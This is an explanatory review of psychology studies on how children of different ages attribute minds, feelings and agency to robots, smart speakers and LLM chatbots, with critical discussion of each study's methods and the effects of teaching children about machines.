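*A Robot Is Not Worth Another* (Manzi, Peretti and colleagues, 2020) tested how much children's views of a robot's mind depend on which robot they see. Italian children aged five, seven and nine saw a picture of a person and a picture of one of two robots. One was Nao, a small humanoid with legs, three-fingered hands and a moulded face. The other was Robovie, which has wheels, arms without hands and a more mechanical head. The children answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five each about perception, emotion, desires and intentions, imagination, and knowledge. The researchers analysed the answers of 144 children.

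On average, the children said yes to 4.6 of every five questions about the person and 2.7 of every five about the robot. Five-year-olds attributed more mental abilities to the robots than older children did, but distinguished less between the two. They rated Nao, the more humanlike robot, above Robovie only for perception and knowledge. The seven- and nine-year-olds rated it higher for everything except imagination, which children of all ages tended to attribute only to people. So a humanlike appearance influenced the older children more.

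The five-year-olds also departed from the usual trend by attributing less emotion to Nao than the older children did. Manzi and colleagues examined the individual questions and found that the youngest children attributed pleasant feelings to Nao but not anger, sadness or fear. They seem to have seen it as a good-natured playmate. How much emotion young children attribute to robots can therefore depend on which feelings a researcher asks about.

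A humanlike body can confuse children who otherwise know what robots are. In 2023, Goldman and colleagues showed 44 three-year-olds and 45 five-year-olds short videos of the humanlike robot Nao and of Dash, a round, blue, one-eyed robot that rolls. They asked whether something biological, such as a heart, or something mechanical, such as gears, belonged inside each robot. The three-year-olds chose each option about equally often, while the five-year-olds correctly chose the mechanical one for both robots. Yet in an interview that included questions about thinking and feeling, the same five-year-olds said Dash lacked such properties but answered at chance for Nao. Three-year-olds answered the interview at chance even about animals, so interviews of this kind probably reveal little about what children that young believe.

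A robot's behaviour also affects whether children think it is alive, and the behaviour that matters most changes between ages three and five. Kim, Yi and Lee (2019), in *Between living and nonliving*, showed 120 Korean children of these ages four videos of a humanoid robot called Vex with an adult. In one, the robot stood still and uttered nonsense syllables. In another it moved at random, in a third it stayed in place but replied sensibly, and in the last it both moved and replied sensibly. Three-year-olds were the most likely to call it alive even when it did neither. Movement counted for more with four-year-olds, and sensible replies with five-year-olds. The researchers had excluded children who had already met humanoid or animal robots, so direct experience with them can't explain the shift. The children may have matured, or learned from people, animals and television. The videos were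 always shown in order from least to most capable behaviour, which may have encouraged some children to change their answers.

The same children can give different answers about robots' minds depending on how they are asked. In *Children's attribution of mental states to humans and social robots*, Goldman, Baumann and colleagues (2025) used the Theory of Mind Scale, a set of short scenarios that test whether a child understands that others may want, know or believe different things. They first gave four-year-olds the scale and an interview, with either a person or the robot Nao as the main character. Children performed similarly on the interview and the scale. In a second study, five-year-olds did the scale with figurines of various humanoid robots and attributed mental states to robots much as they did to people. But when the researchers asked them directly which biological, psychological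 and sensory properties robots have, the children did not treat robots as humanlike.

Goldman and colleagues conclude that preschoolers extend their reasoning about minds to humanoid robots, especially when the scenario suits children. The results are equally consistent with children working out what a story character believes, as they do with Sally and Anne, without thinking that real robots believe anything. By contrast, the preschoolers whom Manzi and colleagues tested with videos of gaze credited the robot with more of a mind in a questionnaire than in their response to its gaze. Questionnaires and other tasks evidently measure different aspects of how a child views a robot's mind.

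### Whether children are playing along

Children may not mean what they say about robots. Kahn and colleagues credit a more precise version of this suspicion to the psychologist Herbert Clark, who argued that people treat a robot much as they treat a character on stage. Someone watching *King Lear* can be dismayed at how Lear treats his youngest daughter without climbing on stage to warn the actor. Clark and Fischer (2023) developed the idea at length in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*. As Rueben (2023) summarises it, people see a machine, take it to depict a character, and then pretend to be dealing with that character. On this account, a child who says that Robovie was scared would be right about the character but would be making no claim about the machine.

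This would explain why children thought Robovie could be hurt but could also be sold. The first answer would be about the character and the second about the machine. But a child who sincerely thinks that robots are something between people and brooms could give the same answers, so they don't show which explanation is right.

Kahn and colleagues gave three reasons for thinking that the children meant what they said, but two of them are not very strong. One was that the children mostly stuck to their views through a long interview in which they were sometimes pressed to explain themselves, but children can keep up a game for longer than an hour. Another was that the children's answers matched their earlier behavior, but children who were playing along would also shake hands and hug.

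In her doctoral research, Severson asked children aged seven and ten about Pleo, a robot dinosaur, and several other things, including a stuffed dog. Whenever a child attributed a capacity to one of them, she asked whether the child had to pretend. Children said they were pretending about the stuffed dog but not about Pleo. Their answers about the dog, where pretence would be expected, show that the question could detect it.

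Rueben doubts that such self-reports can settle much, because people may be poorly aware that they are treating a robot as a depiction. This doubt applies to children at least as much as to adults, but it also weakens the objection. Severson and Carlson note that Clark had in mind deliberate pretence, in which children know both what is real and what they are imagining. If people can pretend without realising it and deny it when asked, it is unclear how their pretending differs from believing.

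Severson and Carlson argued that robots are poor material for pretend play because children don't invent a robot's character. A child who plays with a stuffed animal decides what it is like and what it says. A robot's manner and voice are built in, so it is like Batman or Cinderella, whom children usually impersonate rather than invent. Severson and Carlson may be right about pretend play, but a child's lack of control over a robot's character doesn't settle whether the child believes the robot has a mind. Children at a puppet show don't invent the characters either, and they can still call out a warning to one of them.

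Barker, Severson and Lindner (2018), in *Children's Understanding of Robots*, gave 90 children aged five, seven and nine up to five minutes of free play with Pleo, a robot dinosaur, and the same with a stuffed-animal puppet. The children spent 39 per cent of their time with the puppet in pretend play, compared with 7 per cent of their time with the robot. They spent 23 per cent of their time with Pleo trying to get it to respond to them and responding in turn. However, the researchers counted play as pretence when a child made the toy act as if it were alive, and Pleo moves by itself. A child who was going along with the idea that Pleo was alive would have had little need to do anything the researchers would have counted as pretence.

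Reinecke and colleagues hoped the token test would expose pretence, reasoning that children who were only playing would not give up tokens. But some children gave tokens to the rock. They may have really thought a rock deserved a share, but it seems likelier that the tokens failed to measure belief, since Gelman, Spelke and Meck's preschoolers almost never made mistakes about rocks. The children chose in front of an experimenter, who may have seemed to expect generosity. Reinecke and colleagues concede that the test did not fully rule out pretence, and allow that younger children may sincerely believe robots have minds. But if children gave tokens to the rock without believing it had a mind, the tokens they gave to robots are only weak evidence of such a belief.

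In *Make-Believe and Machine Minds*, Sweezy (2025) asked 45 children aged three to five about the mental states of a child, a robot or a doll, then asked again, offering a prize for saying what they actually believed. If the first answers had been make-believe, attributions to the robot and the doll should have dropped. Overall, the prize did not change them. Among children who understood false belief, however, attributions increased for all three characters. *People, Robots, and Dolls* (Garmon, Sweezy and Severson, 2026) reports the same link with false-belief understanding.

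The result is evidence against pretence, but the rise for the doll is hard to explain. Children who sincerely think dolls have few mental states should not attribute more to them when rewarded for honesty. Perhaps the children who were best at reading other people guessed that the experimenter wanted more yes answers. With only about fifteen children for each character, the study also had a fair chance of missing a modest drop in yes answers.

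Attributing feelings to Robovie doesn't seem to decline with age as having an imaginary companion does, which suggests that it is not a similar kind of make-believe. Severson and Carlson report that about a third of nine-year-olds have an imaginary companion, compared with 9 per cent of twelve-year-olds. In Kahn's study, 67 per cent of nine-year-olds and 70 per cent of twelve-year-olds said Robovie had feelings. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different children, and someone who has outgrown imaginary friends may still enjoy pretending.

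Severson and Woodard (2018), in *Imagining Others' Minds*, point out that children who do more role play also tend to anthropomorphise more. They explain that both activities involve imagining what goes on inside someone else. The link doesn't confirm the pretence objection, because people often imagine others' minds sincerely, for instance when they wonder how a friend took some bad news.

Pretence probably leads young children to attribute more mental life to characters in stories, including, to some extent, toy bears and rocks. It is a less convincing explanation for what the twelve-year-olds in Kahn's study said about a robot they had just met, or what the children in Severson's study said about Pleo.

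### Growing older or belonging to another generation

All these studies compared age groups at roughly one point in time, so they can't separate the effects of age from those of birth year, however large their samples. Fifteen-year-olds may be more sceptical than nine-year-olds because of what happens to children between those ages, or because they were born about six years earlier and spent their early years with different machines and different films about them.

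Age is hardest to separate from generation in the comparison between Reinecke's children and adults. The adults were 34 on average and had grown up when few homes had a machine that could hold a conversation. The decline between ages five and ten is harder to attribute to generation, because the children were at most about six years apart. Age doesn't always have the effect that Kahn and Reinecke found. Severson and Carlson cite a study by Melson and colleagues in which children aged 7 to 15 met a robot dog. Three-quarters said it could have feelings, and the proportion did not reliably differ between age groups. Children may find it easier to credit a dog with feelings than a humanoid on wheels, or fifteen minutes of conversation with the humanoid may give sceptical teenagers more reasons to doubt that it has them.

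Severson and Carlson recommended following several groups of children, born in different years, as they grow up. Researchers could then compare nine-year-olds from different generations and see whether each child's views change with age. They would need questions that make sense to both small children and adults. *The 6-item specific object anthropomorphism scale* may help, since its questions concern one actual object and suit anyone aged five or older. Children scored higher than adults on it, but that comparison, like earlier ones, was between different people rather than the same people at different ages.

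## How children understand smart speakers and chatbots

Most robots that psychologists have shown to children, including Robovie and Nao, have a head and some sort of face. A smart speaker has neither, and it can't look at anything or move around, but it answers when someone speaks to it. If children attribute a mind to a speaker, they do so without the help of a face or a body.

In *The minds of machines* (2023), Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir compared a household device that talks but doesn't move with one that moves but doesn't talk. They interviewed 127 children aged 4 to 11 in the northeastern United States about Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, the disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner Roomba, and the humanoid robot Nao, which both talks and moves. The children first watched a video of each device, about twenty seconds long. Alexa answered a man's questions, Roomba steered around a bedroom, and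 Nao gestured while reciting lines from a film.

Children rated each capacity from 0 ("no") to 3 ("a lot"). They used a similar scale to rate how wrong it would be to hit or yell at the device. They also placed each device on a scale from 0 (a computer) to 5 (a person).

| Average rating | Roomba | Alexa | Nao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, such as thinking and knowing good from bad | 0.66 | 1.06 | 1.19 |
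| Experience, such as pain, hunger and fear | 0.35 | Similar to Roomba | 0.83 |
| Wrong to hit it or yell at it | 1.84 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| More like a person than a computer (0 to 5) | 0.95 | 1.07 | 2.08 |

Children attributed almost as much agency to Alexa as to Nao, and clearly more than to Roomba. But they attributed no more experience to Alexa than to Roomba, and considerably more to Nao. So children seem to take talking as a sign of thought, and a humanlike body as a sign of feeling too. They attributed little of either to Roomba, even though it moves by itself, which is a classic sign of an agent. The devices also differ in other ways, however, and Nao was the only one that most of the children had never come across.

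Flanagan and colleagues also found that children who said that Nao could get upset tended to say that it could feel hunger and pain. Children who said that Alexa could think were also likely to say that it could get upset, but not especially likely to say that it could be hungry. Flanagan and colleagues compare this to how children think of God or spirits, as having thoughts but no body.

This grouping makes the devices harder to compare. The researchers averaged whichever questions went together for each device, so Alexa's agency score includes questions about getting upset and scared, while Roomba's covers only thinking and knowing good from bad. Flanagan told Duke University that children think Alexa has emotions but that a Roomba "doesn't have feelings or mental abilities". That slightly oversimplifies the findings, since Roomba's average agency score was well above zero.

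Children's ratings of how wrong it was to hit or yell at a device hardly differed between devices, even though their ratings of agency and experience did. They may have been concerned about damaging property as well as hurting feelings, and a child may think it wrong to hit a vacuum cleaner only because it is expensive. One ten-year-old objected to yelling because "the microphone sensors might break", and another because the robot would feel sad.

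### What changes with age

As with robots, older children gave all three devices lower ratings. With each year of age, the experience rating fell by about 0.2 points, the agency rating by 0.16 and the wrongness rating by 0.14. Experience ratings fell most steeply for Nao. Over the seven years between the youngest and oldest children, the decline in agency comes to about 1.1 points on a three-point scale.

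However, age did not reliably affect whether children thought a device was more like a computer or a person. Both younger and older children placed the devices nearer to a computer, but the younger children apparently thought that something like a computer could think and feel.

Some of the decline might come from the form of the questions. Young children tend to say yes to yes-or-no questions, and the questions about thinking and feeling began as yes-or-no questions. But age also affected the answers to a question that offered two options other than yes and no. The researchers told children that someone had programmed a device to do one thing, such as clean only the bedroom, and asked whether it had to do that or could choose to do otherwise. For each device, between 54 and 58 per cent of answers were that it could choose. Each extra year of age lowered the odds of this answer by 37 per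 cent. If half of a group of six-year-olds said the device could choose, we would expect about 28 per cent of eight-year-olds to say so.

Children were more willing to attribute choice to a device when it had hurt someone. About three-quarters said that Roomba could have chosen not to hurt a person's toe, and 79 per cent said that Alexa could have chosen not to make someone cry. Most children held this view until around age ten. But they rarely thought the harm was deliberate, so they seem to have seen the devices as careless rather than malicious.

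Children from homes with more kinds of interactive technology did not answer differently. This is weak evidence against learning from experience, because most of the children had encountered at least one type of device, and parents reported only which types, not how often the child used them. A child who talked to Alexa every day could have had the same score as one who had used it once.

### Two speakers and one favourite song

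In *Theory of AI Mind*, Dietz, Outa and colleagues (2023) adapted the false-belief task to find out how people think a smart speaker gets its information. In their videos, a man called Scotty goes into a home office and tells someone called Paisia that his favourite song is "The Wheels on the Bus". Paisia promises to remember and plays it. Scotty then goes into the dining room and tells a second Paisia that his favourite song is "The Itsy Bitsy Spider", which she plays. He returns to the office and asks the first Paisia for his favourite song. The video stops, and the viewer predicts which song will play.

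Viewers saw one of two versions of the same script. In one, both Paisias were women with smartphones. In the other, they were Google Home speakers with different shapes and colours but the same voice. The woman in the office hasn't heard about the spider, so she should play "The Wheels on the Bus". The speaker in the office should play "The Itsy Bitsy Spider", because connected speakers in one home can draw on the same stored information.

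The 57 adults tested mostly gave these answers. Those with several connected speakers at home did no better than the rest, so the adults may have learned the idea elsewhere.

The researchers then tested 131 children aged three to eight over video calls. When the Paisias were women, the children's answers correlated at 0.66 with their performance on ordinary false-belief questions. The children answered much the same way when the Paisias were speakers. By age five, they expected each speaker to know only what Scotty had told it. Among the oldest children, those with several speakers at home appeared to be starting to answer differently, but the effect was not statistically reliable.

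The song task has several advantages over asking children whether Alexa can think. A child might say yes to that question out of habit or politeness, or because "think" seems a reasonable word for what a computer does. In the task, both answers are song titles, so a tendency to say yes doesn't affect the result. The child has to predict what the speaker will do from an idea of how it works, and different ideas lead to different songs. The task also has a correct answer for connected speakers, whether or not they have minds, so researchers can tell whether children are becoming more accurate or just more sceptical.

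A correct answer doesn't always show understanding, though. A three-year-old who ignores what each Paisia has heard and goes by Scotty's latest announcement will choose "The Itsy Bitsy Spider" every time, which is wrong for the women but right for the speakers. Children could therefore get worse at predicting what the speakers will do as they learn about false beliefs, and improve again only when they learn that devices share information.

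Dietz and colleagues conclude that young children start out by reasoning about a talking device as they would about a person or other agent. That is plausible, but children who thought of the speakers as two unconnected gadgets would give the same answers. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't require a theory of mind, just as nobody needs one to understand that two notebooks can contain different information. The results are stronger evidence that young children don't expect speakers to share information than that they think of speakers as agents.

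### What children say about the speaker at home

Slightly older children do sometimes expect speakers to share what they hear. For *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, Andries and Robertson (2023) interviewed 28 Scottish primary-school children in small groups. A boy of about ten worried that a secret told to one Alexa would travel "throughout the Alexa Amazon network" and come out in somebody else's house. A group of nine-year-olds thought that Alexa and Siri might work together to spread secrets. These children did not think of each speaker as a separate person who knows only what she has heard.

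Andries and Robertson also gave a questionnaire to 166 children aged 8 to 11 at two schools. Of the respondents, 92 per cent had a smart speaker at home. The children could answer "maybe", and many did.

| Question about the smart speaker | Yes (%) | Maybe (%) | No (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it smart? | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Can it make decisions? | 33 | 40 | 27 |
| Can it think for itself? | 29 | 39 | 32 |
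| Does it have feelings? | 28 | 37 | 35 |
| Can it feel offended? | 23 | 50 | 27 |
| Does it have friends? | 22 | 42 | 36 |
| Does it choose to do things? | 13 | 32 | 55 |

Far more children thought the speaker was smart than thought it could think for itself. In the interviews, children often took "smart" to mean having quick access to a lot of facts. One of the oldest boys said the designers were the smart ones, not the speaker. Small changes in wording also mattered, since 33 per cent said the speaker could make decisions but only 13 per cent said it chose to do things. Averaging the answers to such questions into one agency score may hide distinctions that children make.

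The children's uncertainty about feelings did not decrease steadily with age. "No" was the most common answer at ages eight and eleven, with 40 per cent in each group, while "maybe" was the most common at nine and ten. If the researchers had accepted only yes or no, they would have counted many undecided children as believers or sceptics.

In the interviews, younger children more often inferred feelings from what the speaker did. Some thought Alexa sang "Happy Birthday" because it was happy, or went quiet after someone shouted because it was sulking. One girl was unsure but had seen a video about how people underestimate animals' feelings, so she thought it best to give speakers the benefit of the doubt. A questionnaire could easily record her precaution as a belief that speakers have feelings.

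Seventy per cent of the children said that it was not acceptable to be rude to Alexa. Some thought it might have feelings, and others were afraid that it would stop playing their songs. One girl said, "It's not nice to practise being not nice," a reason that does not depend on believing that Alexa has feelings.

Several children had theories about how the speaker worked. One thought that people at computers listened and typed the replies, and concluded that Alexa doesn't think for itself. With Robovie, by contrast, most children rejected the correct suggestion that a person was controlling the robot. Another girl accepted that people had programmed Alexa but still wondered, "how does she know that much if she's 6?" The girl seems to have expected Alexa to learn gradually, as she had.

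Younger children tend to attribute more human qualities to voice assistants than older children do. Hamzagic reports in *Alexa, are you real?* that Ying Xu and Mark Warschauer found that over 85 per cent of three- to six-year-olds thought a smart speaker had mental abilities, and over 65 per cent thought it had emotional ones. Most of these children also recognised that it was a small device and said that people had programmed its abilities. Andries and Robertson report that Lauren Girouard-Hallam and colleagues found in 2021 that children credited a familiar voice assistant with intelligence and the ability to form friendships. Older children were less inclined to attribute social and emotional qualities to it.

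Children of different ages also trust voice assistants about different things. *Is the Device Always Right?* (Girouard, 2021) describes a comparison of children aged four and five with children aged seven and eight, all using an unfamiliar voice assistant. The younger group trusted it to provide personal information about the researcher, while the older group trusted it about science and culture. The older children had a better idea of which questions it was likely to answer correctly, rather than simply trusting it less.

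Infants in Johnson, Slaughter and Carey's experiment followed the turns of a faceless object if it had responded to them. But older children may come to see timely replies as a sign that a machine is unlike a person. Andries and Robertson cite a study by Janik Festerling and Iram Siraj in which 27 German children aged six to ten talked with voice assistants. The children, at least in their considered judgments, regarded the assistants' constant readiness to answer as unlike a human, because people are entitled to stay silent or ignore each other.

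### Judging a program that writes and draws

The voice assistants in these studies mostly played music, answered factual questions and followed commands. Chatbots based on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to compose new replies, can also tell stories and keep up a long conversation. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) told 37 American children aged six to ten about a SmartBot that could write and make pictures. The children watched an experimenter type a request and saw the result. The SmartBot had no voice and didn't chat with them.

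Ninety-five per cent of the children said the SmartBot was not alive. About half said it could think for itself, make decisions and choose to do things, but only 22 per cent said it had feelings. On four questions about agency, 43 per cent of answers about the SmartBot were yes, compared with 46 per cent for a human teacher called Ms Shelby. On four questions about experience, the figures were 26 per cent for the SmartBot and 54 per cent for Ms Shelby.

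The near-tie on agency is less striking than it looks, because one of the four questions was whether the SmartBot or Ms Shelby always gives correct information, and a sensible child might say no for both. Ms Shelby, the teacher, scored 54 per cent for experience, which is oddly low given that the questions included whether she was alive and had feelings. She was a character in the researchers' story, so some children may have judged her as a fictional person.

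Age did not reliably affect what the children attributed to the SmartBot. Langer and colleagues suggest that a program without a physical presence may blur the line between human and machine and so delay the usual decline in attributions with age. But they tested only 37 children, so they could easily have missed a modest decline, and the older children did tend to attribute slightly less.

The children also tried to tell whether texts and pictures had come from the SmartBot or from Ms Shelby. Knowing that a program isn't alive evidently didn't help them do this. They were right 49 per cent of the time overall and 43 per cent for faces, often judging artificial faces to be human. Adults were right 59 per cent of the time. Children who used more technology at home did worse. They may have seen more artificial content and grown used to it, but the study didn't measure that.

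### Telling stories with a chatbot and a parent

In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 23 children aged five and six while they made up stories with a chatbot. Only two of the children had used such a chatbot before. The chatbot, Fluffo, ran on the language model GPT-4 and appeared on a screen as a red panda with an animated face, so the study doesn't show how children respond to conversation alone.

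Each child told a story with Fluffo, with a parent, and then with both together, for up to ten minutes each time. Afterwards, the researchers asked the yes-or-no questions that Manzi and colleagues had used for Nao and Robovie. The table gives the average number of yes answers out of five. The researchers dropped a fifth set of questions, about intentions and desires, because more than half of the children had missing answers.

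| Type of capacity | Chatbot | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, such as seeing and hearing | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Emotion | 3.57 | 4.86 |
| Imagination | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Knowledge, such as understanding and learning | 4.44 | 4.85 |

Children rated their parents higher than the chatbot on everything, with the smallest gap for knowledge. The chatbot's scores are well above the 2.7 out of five that children in Manzi's study gave to pictures of robots. But Manzi's sample included older children, and the children in Kim's study had just spent time with a friendly character that knew their names.

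The researchers measured brain activity with functional near-infrared spectroscopy, in which a cap shines light through the skull to track changes in blood oxygen. They had usable recordings from 18 children. They were most interested in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain near the midline, part of which is often active when people think about what others know or intend.

In one part of this region, on the right side, children who credited the chatbot with more perception had more activity when they were alone with it (a correlation of 0.68) but less when the parent joined in (−0.66). There was no such relationship when the child was with only the parent. Kim and colleagues suggest that a child who thinks the chatbot can see and hear works harder to understand its intentions, and that a parent's help makes this less necessary.

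However, the two correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers measured activity in each session relative to the average across sessions, so a child with high activity in one session would tend to have low activity in another. Since activity with the parent alone was unrelated to the child's beliefs about the chatbot, a positive correlation in one of the other two sessions more or less required a negative one in the other. The study also included only 18 children, so the true value of the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

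The session with both partners also always came last. By then the children were used to Fluffo, which could have reduced their brain activity whether or not a parent was there. The prefrontal cortex is also involved in controlling attention and emotions, as well as in thinking about other minds. Children with more activity while alone with the chatbot reported feeling more scared, but this result was exploratory, and the researchers asked about mood only once, after all three sessions.

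Children's beliefs about the mind of the chatbot, Fluffo, did not predict how many turns they took in conversation or whom they wanted to tell stories with next time. Half of the 20 children who answered wanted to tell stories with both Fluffo and their parent. Children took turns over four times as often with a parent as with Fluffo. A researcher checked Fluffo's replies before it spoke.

### A companion and a machine

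*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of users under 18, published between 2022 and 2025. In 20 of them, children formed a social relationship with a chatbot. Some treated it as a close friend or a parental figure they could share secrets with, while others treated it more like a teacher or a teammate in a game. In 12 studies, children explained a chatbot's failures or limitations in human terms. They might say that a silent chatbot was hungry, tired, scared or dead.

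Eight studies described children who know that a chatbot is a program but treat it as a social being, which Jayathilake and Ma call dual consciousness. A child may explain that people programmed it and then ask what its favourite colour is. Jayathilake and Ma interpret this as a willing suspension of disbelief, an idea similar to the view that people treat a robot as a character on stage.

But children may not have any disbelief to suspend. Knowing that people made a machine conflicts with believing that it has feelings only if nothing people make can have feelings, and children may not assume that. The preschoolers in Xu and Warschauer's study said that a speaker had mental and emotional abilities because people had programmed those abilities into it. A child may also ask a chatbot about its favourite colour just to see what it will say. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would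 need to ask children what they think the chatbot's answer shows.

The review also includes ten studies of chatbots that appeared as something other than a person, such as a tree, an emu or a lagoon. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that fluent, responsive conversation may be enough to make children anthropomorphise a chatbot, whatever it looks like. But many of these chatbots also had cartoon faces, voices or moving bodies, which makes them poor tests of the effect of conversation alone. The ratings of Alexa in Flanagan's study are better evidence, though Alexa has a humanlike voice.

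Jayathilake and Ma draw several conclusions about age that the studies can't firmly support. They report that only adolescents treat a chatbot as a romantic partner or deliberately abuse it, but both findings come from a single study. They also assigned each study to every developmental stage its participants covered, so something that only ten-year-olds did could also count as a finding about six-year-olds. Most of the studies were short, and 28 of the 35 used OpenAI's models. The studies can show that some children form attachments to chatbots, but not how common this is or how long it lasts.

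Companies have begun to put language models into toys. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) contrasts these toys with earlier talking toys such as Hello Barbie, which could hold only limited conversations. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes a classroom study in which young children chose what an AI version of a familiar toy should be like, then talked to the character and tested how it behaved.

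Toys that use language models fall between stuffed animals, whose characters children invent, and robots, whose characters are built in. The child decides what the toy should be like, but the language model may add details the child never chose or drop ones the child expected to last.

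## Whether teaching and experience change the judgment

A child who has a smart speaker at home may differ from one who doesn't in many ways besides knowing about speakers. Teaching experiments avoid this problem because researchers randomly choose which children learn something about a machine, then compare the two groups' answers. If the answers differ, the lesson is the most likely reason.

A lesson can change a child's answer in several ways. Suppose an adult tells a girl that the robot Nao can't be sad, and ten minutes later she agrees. She may have learned a fact about Nao. She may have adopted a general rule that machines can't be sad, which she would also apply to Alexa. Or she may have learned only what the adults in the room want to hear. To find out which, researchers could ask her about a different machine or watch how she treats Nao when nobody is questioning her, but few have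 done either.

### A robot with a remote control

Somanader, Saylor and Levin (2011), in *Remote control and children's understanding of robots*, introduced 66 children aged four and five to Sparky, a silver robot with a head, eyes and wheels. Sparky rolled up to a coloured ball, hit it, rolled back and did the same with another ball. For half of the children, it seemed to do this by itself. For the others, an experimenter explained that a red button made Sparky hit the red ball and a green button made it hit the green one, and then pressed the buttons. The buttons were fake, and in both conditions a second experimenter steered the robot from the next room.

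The researchers then asked whether Sparky could see, think, remember the child and count to five. Children who had seen the remote control said yes to 40 per cent of these questions, compared with 59 per cent for the others. The difference was clearest for seeing and remembering. Seeing the remote control had no reliable effect on whether children thought Sparky got hungry or was alive, which few had believed to begin with. It also had no reliable effect on their answers to most questions about wires, metal and other mechanical properties.

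Sparky moved the same way for both groups, so the children were not judging by movement alone. Somanader and colleagues suggest that the children drew on what they knew about remote controls, even though the two large buttons looked nothing like an ordinary remote. If so, learning affected their judgment. But movement also looks less self-started when it follows a button press, and a fixed detector could respond to that.

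The result is less certain for the younger children. When the experimenter asked whether Sparky had moved by himself or something else had made him move, 28 of the 32 five-year-olds answered correctly, but only 18 of the 34 four-year-olds did, about as many as would be expected from guessing. The remote control had little effect on children's answers to questions about a person and a television, but the overall analysis did not establish that its effect was larger for the robot.

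At most, the children learned something about Sparky itself. Somanader and colleagues think children judge complex machines case by case. If so, seeing Sparky's remote control need not affect what they think of the next robot.

### Telling children that a robot has no feelings

*Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) reports a Dutch experiment with a much more explicit lesson. Each of 144 children aged eight and nine spent about twelve minutes with the robot Nao, which chatted, told a story, danced and played a guessing game. An experimenter interrupted fourteen times. With half of the children, she made unrelated remarks, such as ones about fairy tales or football. She told the other half that Nao couldn't think on its own, didn't like or dislike anything and couldn't be happy or sad. The robot said the same things to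 everyone, and the two sets of remarks were almost equally long.

Another researcher then asked the children to rate their agreement with various statements about Nao from 1 to 5, and to place Nao on a scale from 1 (a person) to 9 (a machine). The last column of the table shows each difference divided by the typical spread of answers within a group, so that results on the two scales can be compared.

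| What the children rated | After unrelated remarks | After hearing what Nao lacks | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nao chooses, thinks, has emotions and knows it is a robot | 3.53 | 1.60 | 3.0 |
| Nao is a kind of person, remembers talking, and isn't fake or like a machine | 3.53 | 2.22 | 2.1 |
| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 | 1.3 |
| Nao is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 | 1.2 |
| I can trust Nao | 4.33 | 3.89 | 0.6 |
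| Person or machine (1 to 9) | 5.03 | 6.00 | 0.6 |
| Talking to Nao felt like talking to a person | 3.78 | 3.46 | 0.4 |
| Nao is a friend | 3.89 | 3.75 | 0.2 |

All the differences except the last were statistically reliable. By far the largest was on the statements that most resembled what the experimenter had just said. She had told the children that Nao couldn't think for itself, be happy or sad, or choose what to do. The children then rated whether Nao could think for itself, be happy and angry, and choose what it did. Van Straten and colleagues recognised this overlap and used the measure in the second row as a check. But that measure included the statement "Nao is like a machine", and the experimenter had repeatedly called Nao a machine.

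When the children placed Nao on a scale between a person and a machine, the lesson moved their average answer by only one point, to just past the middle. They may not have absorbed the lesson as fully as their other answers suggest. But the scale used a picture of a laptop for the machine, and a robot with arms and legs looks more like a person than a laptop, so some children may have been judging by appearance.

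The researchers think that the children's wish to please had little influence, because the questions weren't sensitive and no answer was obviously desirable. That seems optimistic, since after fourteen remarks from an adult, most eight-year-olds would know which answers she considered correct, even if somebody else was asking. The drop in trust is better evidence that the children did more than repeat what they had been told, because the experimenter had never said that Nao was untrustworthy.

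The children also saw some evidence for what the experimenter told them. When Nao asked about fries and pancakes, she suggested that the child answer "pizza", and Nao couldn't respond properly. Later she turned Nao around, and it carried on as if it were still facing the child. These demonstrations showed limits to what Nao could understand and notice, which are matters of agency, but the children had to take her word that Nao couldn't be happy or sad. The experiment can't show how much of the change came from the demonstrations and how much from the statements.

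The researchers did not test later whether the effect lasted. Once all the children had taken part, they explained to both groups that robots lack human capacities. This was fair to the children, but it left no untaught group for a later comparison.

### Why earlier explanations had failed

Before this experiment, explaining robots to children seemed to have little effect. Van Straten and colleagues cite three studies:

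- Sherry Turkle and colleagues explained to children how a robot worked and let them control it. The children felt as much companionship with it as before.
- Bumby and Dautenhahn found that children credited a robot with feelings and free will even after watching someone program it.
- Kory Westlund and colleagues introduced a robot to some children as a friend and to others as a machine. Both groups said much the same about its mental abilities.

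Van Straten and colleagues suggest that these lessons covered the wrong subject. The lessons explained that a robot is built, programmed and not alive, but children often think that such a thing can still have a mind. This would not have surprised the preschoolers who told Xu and Warschauer that people had programmed a speaker's abilities. The newer lesson was about the mind itself. The earlier studies also used cruder measures, such as group discussions and yes-or-no questions, which might have missed a partial change.

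The newer lesson may also have worked because it gave children the answers. Children who learned how a robot works had to decide for themselves whether it had feelings, and they mostly didn't decide that it had none, whereas children in the newer study heard the conclusion from an adult. To separate the two explanations, researchers could teach one group only the mechanism and another only the conclusion, then ask both the same detailed questions.

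Kory Westlund's study is unusual because it also recorded how children behaved. Children who were introduced to the robot as a friend looked at it slightly differently from those who were introduced to it as a machine, but the two groups spoke, smiled and behaved politely to much the same extent. How the robot was introduced seems to have affected children's quick reactions more than their answers, the reverse of what the fixed-tracker hypothesis predicts. But gaze is hard to interpret, and van Straten and colleagues warn against relying on it alone.

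### A robot that describes its own limits

In the Dutch experiment, the experimenter gave the information because a robot that explains that it has no self-awareness might seem to have some. In a later study, *Transparent robots* (2023), the robot gave the information itself. It told some of the 276 children, aged eight to ten, that it was a machine without human psychological capacities, and didn't mention the subject to the others. The children who were told this trusted the robot less and felt less close to it.

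The earlier study had not clearly shown this drop in closeness. Children may be more put off when a robot they have just met tells them it has no feelings than when someone else tells them. But the earlier study also found slightly less closeness among the children who had heard about Nao's limits, and it had half as many participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

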